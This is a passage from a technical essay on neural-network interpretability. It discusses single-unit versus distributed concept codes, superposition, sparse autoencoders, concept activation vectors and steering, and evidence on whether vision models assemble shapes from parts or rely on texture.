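The random-rotation control showed that concepts line up with single units more often than expected by chance, so something in training must favour units over other directions. Dropout is one candidate because it switches off units rather than arbitrary directions, so a layer and a rotated version of it no longer perform equally well during training.

Functions such as ReLU, which act on each unit separately, can also affect how a network spreads information over its units. In a purely linear network, a later layer can undo any rotation of an earlier one, but a ReLU between them generally makes this impossible. Suppose two photographs both have a window signal of 1, but one has a wheel signal of 3 and the other a wheel signal of 2. A unit that computes window − wheel gets −2 and −1, and the ReLU turns both into zero, so the difference is lost. Separate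 wheel and window units keep it. This shows that units are special directions for the network, but not that human concepts will align with them. Gale and colleagues found that ReLU networks usually had only a few more local codes than networks with a smoother function, and thought this might be because ReLU networks train faster.

A sparsity penalty has a more direct influence. It raises the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of a layer's activations. If one unit carries a concept with an activation of 1, the sum is 1. If two units carry it with activations of 0.71 each, the activation vector has about the same length, but the sum is 1.42. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards putting each concept on as few units as possible, at least when few concepts are present at a time. A penalty on squared activations doesn't have this effect because it is about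 the same in both cases.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also matter. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the gradients of two weights are typically 1 and 0.1, Adam moves both by about the same amount. Because it scales each weight separately, it would take a different path if the layer were rotated first. Adam therefore also gives individual weights and units a special role, though this alone doesn't determine what the units come to represent.

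Gale and colleagues found that the data and the form of the answers had larger effects. Local codes became rarer as the researchers switched off more of the block of ones shared by members of a class, and disappeared when about 40% of it was off. A network can only develop a dedicated unit for a concept if the concept's examples reliably share a feature.

There were also very few local codes when the network had one output unit per class, as image classifiers do. Gale and colleagues therefore predicted that local codes would be most common in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, but rare in the layer just before the output. Results from large classifiers don't fit this prediction well, at least by the class selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth, and in the ResNet-50 of Ranadive and colleagues it was the last group of layers that stayed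 selective.

### Large language models

The argument from dropout applies only to models trained with dropout, which large language models may not be. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their full training settings, so outsiders often can't tell whether they used dropout.

There is also less reason to use dropout in such models. Srivastava and colleagues proposed it for large networks with limited training data. A language model trained on an enormous collection of text, most of it only once, is less likely to overfit.

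The findings on batch normalisation don't transfer directly to transformers either. Transformers usually normalise across all the activations for one piece of text, not across many examples for one unit, and neither Morcos and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested that kind of normalisation. A penalty on large weights, which is still common, favours splitting work among duplicate units, but in the linear case it doesn't favour mixing different concepts in one unit.

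Dropout cannot explain polysemantic units in a model trained without it. One possible explanation is that the layer represents more features than it has units.

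## Looking for a concept in a combination of units

If a layer represents more features than it has units, most of those features can't each have their own unit, and a search through single units will miss them. Such a search can fail even when the layer has enough units. After the 45-degree rotation of the wheel and window units, neither unit is a wheel detector, but the difference between their activations is proportional to the wheel signal (provided no ReLU has cut off a negative value). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a similar case where the hidden units don't align with the network's two inputs, but a change of coordinates recovers both inputs exactly. A negative result for single units is therefore evidence against the single-unit claim, but not against the learning claim.

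### Random directions are a weak rival

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were early to doubt that individual units are more meaningful than combinations of them. In an AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits, they looked at the held-out images that most activated a single unit or a random direction, which is a random weighted combination of units. One unit in the digit network responded most to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction responded most to twos with a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for units, so they concluded that the meaning is in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

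The rotation control of Bau and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion, and it is the better evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged top examples by eye, a method that later proved misleading for BERT, and they note that their analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

But doing better than a random direction is not hard. In a layer of 256 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. If the network represents "wheel" in a direction spread over twenty units, a random direction will almost certainly miss it. The control compares units with arbitrary mixtures, and testing whether units also do better than the best mixture requires searching for that mixture.

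### One unit against a weighted combination

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for concepts in combinations of AlexNet's units, using the labelled photographs from network dissection. For each of 682 concepts outlined in the photographs, they found the single unit whose active area best matched the concept. They then fitted one weight for every unit in the layer, so that the weighted sum of the units' on-off maps would predict which pixels show the concept. In a second task, covering 1,189 concepts, they predicted only whether a photograph contained the concept.

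If the fitting works, a combination can't do worse than a single unit on the photographs used for fitting, because setting all the other weights to zero makes the combination equivalent to that unit. Fong and Vedaldi therefore scored both on other photographs. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
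|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Say whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as a single unit. Most of the concepts for which it scored lower had few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image, so the fitting procedure is a more likely cause than the network representing each concept with a single unit.

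The combinations need only part of the layer. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, performance on the outlining task stopped improving at about 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present took about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. These numbers are similar to the ablation results, where accuracy on one kind of scene depended on a few dozen units.

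A single unit can also respond to several concepts. Unit 66 in the last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests a concept like "farm animal's body" that the label set lacks. In the outlining task, about 15% of the first-layer units were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts, while many units in the other layers were the best match for none.

The concept units found by network dissection are still real. For 82% of the concepts in the last layer, units that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. An airplane unit is part of the code for airplanes, but usually not all of it. In many photographs of a dog or a train, the best single unit did not overlap with the object at all, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

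Researchers can also compare the lists of weights for different concepts, which a single unit doesn't allow. In the outlining task, the direction for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" (cosine 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). The direction for "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", though the cosine was only 0.17.

The training task seems to affect how distributed the code is. Combinations improved on single units by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without labels, for example to predict sound or track motion. Single units may therefore look better in classifiers than in networks trained some other way.

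However, these weights all come from a model that the researchers fitted, and the network may never calculate the same sum. A good combination shows that the layer contains easily readable information about the concept. This is co-activation for a direction instead of a unit, and it doesn't establish a functional role.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a way to measure a concept's effect on the output. To test whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" output, a researcher does the following.

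1. Collect photographs that show the concept (striped things) and random photographs that mostly don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side. This is the *concept activation vector*, v.
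5. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra logit rises as the layer's activations move along v.
6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it rises.

If h(a) is the zebra logit as a function of the layer's activations a, step 5 is

S = ∇h(a) · v

Suppose a layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, more "stripes" would raise the logit, and the photograph counts towards the score. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.8.

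Any two sets of photographs yield some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious finding that dots mattered to "zebra" in one layer of GoogLeNet. The concepts that survived in the networks they tested included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and "female" for aprons. The networks did not have to predict any of these concepts as a class.

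To check the concept scores against a known answer, they also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on the caption should fail when it is missing, so accuracy on pictures without captions indicates what each network had learned to use. All four networks relied more on the picture than the caption for cabs, but which they relied on more for cucumbers varied. The concept scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people tried to judge what the networks relied on from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, they were right 52% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

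This is some evidence that concept vectors meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, though the evidence for functional role is limited. The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises every zebra logit very slightly still gets the maximum score of 1. The derivative also measures only how sensitive the logit is to a tiny change along the concept's direction, not whether the network relies on that direction when it classifies ordinary zebra images.

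### When the vector means something else

Freiesleben points out a more basic problem. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "basketball", and the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection. A classifier that detects orange perfectly separates the photographs with basketballs from those without, so the vector may stand for orange. Repeating the fit with new random photographs won't reveal the mistake, because the positive examples are the same basketballs every time. The researcher would have to add pumpkins and traffic cones to the photographs without basketballs, and some blue basketballs to the photographs with them.

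Kim and colleagues found something like this in a real collection. When they sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, which they suggest may relate to the suits and ties a CEO might wear.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the problem was common among probes they trained on a ResNet-50. Probes trained on false positives alone were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones, and their vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the two vectors for a concept. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects from the same room, had a cosine of only 0.44. So a typical concept vector was closer to a vector for the concept's usual surroundings than the sink vector was to the toilet vector.

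Next they replaced the background of each test photograph with a random one. The ordinary probes fell from 83% accuracy to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The network may process such unusual images badly, but that is unlikely to be the main cause, because probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59% on the same images. For the ordinary probes, 16% of the positive evidence for a concept came from inside the object's outline. The probe for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the photograph, perhaps to detect sky.

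High accuracy was easy to get because a layer has so many activations. For each of the 148 concepts, many different vectors would have perfectly separated the 50 training photographs that showed the concept from the 50 that didn't.

The vectors were still of some use. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. We would expect this from a vector that combines "dog" with lawns, leads and sofas. It also means that the failure is largely due to the probe. The network may well represent dogs separately from lawns, in a direction that the probe didn't find.

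### How a layer can hold more features than units

The labelled photographs cover more than four times as many concepts as AlexNet's last convolutional layer has units. If the layer represents even half of those concepts, some must share units. Olah and colleagues proposed *superposition* as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents each feature as its own direction and uses more directions than it has units, which causes some interference between features.

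The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. The three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
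|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it comes through perfectly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, that figure rises to 50%, and the network would do better to represent two features well and ignore the third.

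Larger layers have room for many more features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.03. The combined interference from ten other active features is then about √10 × 0.03, or 0.1 of the signal, and with 1,000 others active it would be about as large as the signal.

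Single-unit tests on the two-unit layer would be misleading. The first unit rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, and the second distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3, so neither unit represents a single feature. Ablating the first unit erases feature 1 and weakens the other two to 0.75. A researcher would see broad, uneven damage and might conclude that the layer has no separate features, although it has three.

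The arithmetic proves that such a code can work and that it would produce polysemantic units, but not that trained networks use it. Many polysemantic units could also come from features that people have no word for, like the farm animal's torso.

### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors need a list of concepts in advance. If superposition is right, one can try to recover the directions without a list, by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any given activation. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that does this. It turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

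f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The W's are weights and the b's are constants. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, and the corresponding number in f is how strongly that feature is active. In its classic form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder uses few at a time. The columns of W_dec have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening its column. Afterwards, people or a language model describe each feature from the inputs that activate it. This method has the same weaknesses for features as it has for neurons.

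On the two-unit layer, a good autoencoder would find v₁, v₂ and v₃, but the penalty can also favour a different answer. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding them from v₁ and v₂ incurs a penalty of 2λ, while using a fourth direction that points at (0.5, 0.87) incurs only λ. If the two features often occur together, training will favour the fourth direction. An autoencoder may therefore learn a single feature for "red car" where the network combines separate features for "red" and "car".

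A researcher can test what a feature does by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs, a method called *steering*. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models in 2024, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. This effect is more specific than those of most single-unit ablations. But as with the sentiment neuron, it shows only what the feature can do when someone artificially raises or sets its activation. Subtracting the feature when it is active at its normal level is the better test of whether the model relies on it.

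If these directions are closer to human concepts than single units are, people should find them easier to understand. Colin and several of the same collaborators tested this in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) by having people judge both kinds of feature in an image classifier. People found sparse distributed features easier to interpret than single units, especially in the deepest layers. This supports the claim that networks learn human concepts and weakens the claim that single units represent them, though the network may not use every feature that people easily recognise.

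Colin and colleagues' later comparison of six vision transformers suggests that features may be easier to understand when they activate in compact, simple patches of a photograph. People's descriptions agreed more closely for networks with such features, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.88. However, six networks is a small sample, and two other measures of interpretability showed weaker relationships that were not significant.

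### Do the features belong to the network?

An untrained network is a good control because a method that detects learned concepts should find none in it. Yet sparse autoencoders also produce features with clear descriptions when applied to transformers with random weights. This is probably because even a random transformer starts from the same embedding each time the word "Tuesday" occurs, so its activations still fall into groups that an autoencoder can separate and a person can label. A readable description is therefore not enough to show that a network learned a concept in training. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can answer that the features of trained models may still be learned concepts, even if their descriptions are not good evidence of it. They can add that the structure of the input does much less to explain features for abstract matters, or features that change behaviour sensibly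 when altered. That seems right, but it means that features need the same causal tests as units.

A second, practical criticism is that supervised methods often outperform sparse autoencoders, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. If an autoencoder had found the model's own direction for a concept, we would expect that direction to do about as well as a probe. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since a probe gets labelled examples of the concept and may exploit the concept's usual background, as the car and building probes did. An autoencoder can also bring up a concept nobody thought to look for. That makes autoencoders useful for exploring, but the features they list may still not be the network's own.

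The rebuilt activations also differ from the original ones, so part of what the model computes goes into an error term that no feature describes. Some features split into several narrower ones, and some fail to activate on inputs that fit their description because a more specific feature activates instead.

### Circuits that are sparse in single neurons

Researchers put up with these defects largely because they believed that single neurons gave no compact account of how a language model does anything. Arora and colleagues challenge this. They looked for the smallest set of parts with which Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, can make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". To test a set, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how far the model still preferred the right form of the verb:

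faithfulness = (preference with only the set − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

If the preference for "have" is 4 logits in the full model, 0 in the fully averaged model, and 3.8 in the model with only the chosen set intact, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out the chosen set instead, which should remove the preference.

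About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. These sets were as small as the sets of features from autoencoders eight times as wide as the layers they describe. Arora and colleagues got sets this small by making two changes. They used the neurons themselves, whereas earlier comparisons had used the output of each block of neurons after a matrix had mixed them together. This change alone made the sets about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of estimating which parts matter with a less noisy one.

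The first change fits the idea that applying a function to each unit separately gives units a special role, because the mixing happens after that function. It may also explain part of why researchers are pessimistic about neurons, since some of the "neurons" that compared so badly with autoencoder features were already mixtures.

A harder task, naming the capital of a given city's state, also involved individual neurons. Small groups of them represented the step from city to state, and altering these groups changed the answer.

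The result weakens the inference from "no single neuron stands for the concept" to "neurons are the wrong place to look". It doesn't restore the claim of one unit per concept, because a code that uses two hundred neurons to distinguish singular from plural is still distributed, and a neuron that takes part in subject-verb agreement may do something unrelated in other sentences. The evidence also comes from sentences that followed four simple templates.

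### Directions tied to words

Researchers can also choose directions by which words they make a model more likely to output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for every token in the vocabulary of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations alters the model's present and later outputs, and averaged the results over a thousand texts to remove effects specific to any one text. The direction for "soccer" generally makes the model more likely to output "soccer", either immediately or later in the text.

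The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". The directions also revealed steps that the model never wrote down. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

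Their most informative experiment on where a concept is located split the concept's activations into two parts. They recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then separated the result into the part that a combination of 16 word directions could rebuild and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. After scaling both parts to the same size, they used each in turn to replace the item the model had chosen. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the first part and in 5% with the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from reactivating the word directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

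A probe trained on the whole activation could easily have learned the other 93% and classified the concept very well, while missing nearly everything that determines whether the model can name it. Gurnee and colleagues chose the word directions for their effect on output, so some advantage was expected, but it was surprising that the remainder failed almost completely.

The remainder may have other functions. In one test, the model was asked to continue a passage that called for an adjective next. It supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the active directions. The word appeared only when the model was asked what part of speech would come next. The model evidently used the distinction in both cases but made it available for naming only in the second. Ablating the "adjective" direction might therefore leave the model's grammar intact, and a researcher who tested only grammar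 would wrongly conclude that the direction had no function.

The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. It also shares a limit that Freiesleben finds in concept activation vectors, which need examples that a person has already sorted. Both methods start from concepts people have, so neither can discover a concept that people have no word for.

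## Testing whether layers rise from simple to complex concepts

The popular view also holds that layers learn increasingly complex concepts from input to output. As Freiesleben and König describe it, early layers learn edges in images or syllables in sound, while layers near the output learn concepts such as "wheel" or "noun". People who argue about this hierarchy claim may mean any of three things.

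1. **Appearance:** complex concepts become readable only in later layers. To test this, a researcher looks for the same list of concepts in every layer.
2. **Assembly:** the network computes its later concepts from earlier ones, such as a car from wheels and windows. Testing this takes evidence about the weights between layers, or about what happens when the parts change places.
3. **Human order:** the sequence of layers matches the way people divide the world into parts, objects and kinds. Testing this requires an ordering that doesn't come from the network, such as a dictionary or a brain scan.

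Showing that simple concepts appear in earlier layers than complex ones is the easiest test, but it gives the weakest evidence that a network builds the complex concepts from the simple ones. A network could have units that detect wheels in a middle layer and a unit that detects cars in a late one, yet still detect cars from shiny paint and tarmac rather than from wheels.

### Counting concepts layer by layer

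Bau and colleagues used network dissection, which matches units to labelled regions of photographs, on all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The table compares the eleventh layer, conv5_1, with the last, conv5_3.

| Layer | Object classes matched | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Conv5_1 matched the most parts and the last layer matched the most object classes, so parts peak shortly before objects. The rise in objects is large, but the last layer matched only three fewer parts than conv5_1, and most of the part labels are just halves of objects. The complex concepts also don't replace the simpler ones, since the last layer matched as many colours as conv5_1 and more materials.

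The number of concepts matched in each layer depends on which concepts have labels. The 2020 set has labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, but not for edges or curves, so a layer full of excellent curve detectors would have almost no matches. Adding a thousand labels for kinds of curve might well make the total number of matched concepts peak in an early layer.

The wiring of a convolutional network also produces part of the order. A unit in VGG-16's first layer receives input from only 3 × 3 pixels, so it can't detect a wheel whatever its weights are. The region of the image that can affect a unit, its *receptive field*, grows with every layer. It is 132 × 132 pixels in conv5_1, or about 35% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and 196 × 196 in conv5_3, or about 77%. An object that fills half the photograph fits into the second region but not the first. This explains why detectors for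 large objects can't appear in early layers, but not why they appear at all, since an untrained VGG-16 has the same receptive fields.

Bau and colleagues also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens. It works in the opposite direction from the classifier, turning 512 random numbers into pixels over 15 convolutional layers. Matches with objects and parts are most numerous in a middle layer, where 41 units match parts and 19 match objects. If the hierarchy mirrored the classifier's, objects would be most common in the first layers. The difference may be partly due to the measure, because maps in the first layers have only 4 × 4 positions, each covering about 6% of the picture, which is too coarse to outline a kitchen stool.

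Saying that a concept "appears" at some layer can also mislead, because each layer is computed from the one before and can't contain information about the photograph that the earlier layer lacked. It can only make that information easier to extract. Suppose two units, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one of them is on". A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the units with a threshold, can't separate (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), their sum is 1 when exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe would find the concept in the second layer but miss it in the first.

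Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) therefore use a stronger reader in *Cause and Effect*. They keep the network fixed up to the layer being tested and retrain everything after it to detect the concept, starting from the existing weights. If the retrained layers cannot detect the concept, they argue, the original ones could not have used it either. In their example, a network that guesses people's jobs from photographs is likely to discard shoe colour after the first few layers.

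A retrained section that starts early contains all the later layers, so in principle it can detect anything that a section starting later can. By this measure, concepts can disappear with depth but can't emerge, which is the reverse of the expected order. The two results are compatible because the linear probe measures where a concept becomes easy to read, while the retrained section measures where the network loses it. The linear probe is closer to what people mean by the hierarchy claim, but a "late" concept is then one that becomes easy for a linear probe to read only in later layers.

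### The car circuit

The best-known evidence for assembly comes from work on circuits by Olah and colleagues, who found a car detector in mixed4c, a layer a little past the middle of InceptionV1. In a convolutional network, the weights from one unit to another form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. If a weight is positive, the earlier unit excites the later one by firing at that position. The grids show that windows excite the car detector at the top of its field and wheels excite it at the bottom.

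An invented example shows why the positions are important. Suppose the unit computes

car = ReLU(windows above − windows below + wheels below − wheels above)

A photograph with windows above wheels gives 2. Turned upside down, it gives −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. A unit that only added up windows and wheels would respond equally to both photographs. The real grids fit the first kind of unit better, which is evidence that the network uses the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence.

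This interpretation depends on the earlier units being named correctly. If the "wheel" unit really responds to any dark circle, the circuit builds its car detector from dark circles rather than wheels. A weight also shows only what the earlier unit would contribute if it fired. In ordinary photographs, the car unit's dependence on wheels is also determined by the activations and by the many small weights that a diagram leaves out. Olah and colleagues mention such weights in their curve circuit and say they don't understand what the weights do. A more direct test would be to silence the wheel units and measure how much the car unit's response to cars falls.

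The next layer fits the popular view less well. It spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, an example of superposition, and has no pure car detector. Counting car detectors layer by layer would therefore suggest that the concept had disappeared right after the network assembled it.

Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads on two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in units that respond to both. This surprised the researchers because detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier. They also found more direct connections that bypass the two pathways. They left testing the circuit by editing its weights for a later article.

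These are two of only three circuits that the essay works through. The third detects curves, and it is the only one whose learned weights the essay reports replacing with handwritten ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later devoted an article to it, *Curve Circuits*. Olah and colleagues call their evidence from other networks anecdotal, and it concerns curves and other low-level features. So the strongest evidence is for a circuit that detects a simple concept, while the evidence that networks assemble whole objects comes from a few hand-picked cases in one network.

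### Classifying without assembling wholes

A network may be able to classify photographs well without assembling parts into whole objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't assemble parts this way. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which even the units of the last convolutional layer respond to only a small square of the photograph. The network calculates how strongly each square supports each class, then averages over all the squares. The position of a square therefore makes no difference, and five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a whole bicycle would.

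BagNets that used squares of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the photograph, had the right class among their top five answers 87.6% of the time. With squares of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, as good as AlexNet's. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. The squares that most influenced the answer were often unexpected. For example, BagNets identified the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background.

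BagNets show that classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require assembling whole objects. Brendel and Bethge also offer some evidence that VGG-16, an ordinary network, mostly doesn't assemble them either. They scrambled photographs into textures that keep the local features but destroy the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these images very hard. This comparison favours the network, because the scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations. Brendel and Bethge couldn't run the test on ResNets, for which the scrambling doesn't work, but they found that distant parts of a photograph interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks than in VGG-16.

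Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made shape and texture compete. They produced 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. The score, called *shape bias*, counts only answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

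People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet's low score is consistent with its having the car circuit, since a network can contain a unit that depends on wheels and windows while most of its answers depend on other units. But the score suggests that such circuits are a poor guide to how the network usually produces its answers.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which gets 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. The same ResNet-50 architecture can therefore learn to use larger shapes when small patches aren't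 enough.

### Whether "texture" is the right word

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the competing-cue images. The borrowed textures also carried some outline, they covered the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the intact photographs.

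| | Cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled | Cut into 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled | Texture smoothed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the photographs' texture was smoothed away, and nearly three quarters when the photographs were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Shuffling preserves texture, so this network can't be relying mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, but the cuts also add false edges, which may account for some of the loss from shuffling.

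This saves only part of the assembly claim. Shuffling nine large pieces would usually separate a car's wheels from its windows, and the basic network still kept 83% of its accuracy. But people kept 96.5% of theirs, even though they know how a car fits together. With 16 categories and photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, one recognisable piece is often enough to identify the object. The experiment measures which cues an observer needs, but the observer may also be able to use others.

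A test of whether a network *can* use the arrangement of an image's parts has to make every other cue useless. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. A model scores only if it names both images correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

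Scores for 86 models ranged from almost nothing to close to the human level. A vision transformer trained on labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, got 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal (76.4% and 75.0%). BagNets scored near chance. Training on repainted photographs hardly helped, although it greatly raises shape bias. Doshi and colleagues point out that shape bias can rise just because a network responds less to texture. A network that gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers has a shape bias of 25%. If 40 of the texture answers become errors, its shape bias rises to 50%, though it is no better at recognizing shapes.

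They also tested which layers matter for this task. In the transformer DINOv2, which got 61.1% of the pairs right, they let each image patch draw only on its close neighbours, in one layer at a time. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers. Limiting patches to distant parts of the image did little harm. The model therefore seems to combine distant pieces into a whole in its middle layers. This evidence comes from interfering with the computation rather than from naming units, and it is the best support for the idea that current vision models assemble wholes from parts. The experiment doesn't show whether those parts are ones a person would name, such as an ear or a trunk.

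Reports on other recent models disagree mainly because they measure different things. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) puts the shape bias of most networks at 0.2 to 0.4, whatever their design or training data. Training modelled on the development of human vision raised it to 0.70 in one version and 0.83 in another. A third version reached the human range, which starts at 0.88, the average for children aged four to six. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that language guidance during training moves them towards shape. Models that answer questions about images may lean towards shape by default, and a prompt can change this somewhat, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

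Recent models do better when researchers test whether they can use shape, rather than whether they prefer it to texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test whether transformers separate objects from their background, and random textures made no difference to the result in several models. The general claim that networks only see texture is therefore out of date. Many current models can use shape, but some still follow texture when the two conflict.

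### Parts, objects and kinds

People also arrange concepts by generality. For example, a husky is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) asked in *HINT* whether networks trained only on specific labels such as "husky" and "Persian cat" also learn the general categories. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in this kind of hierarchy. Their test had three steps.

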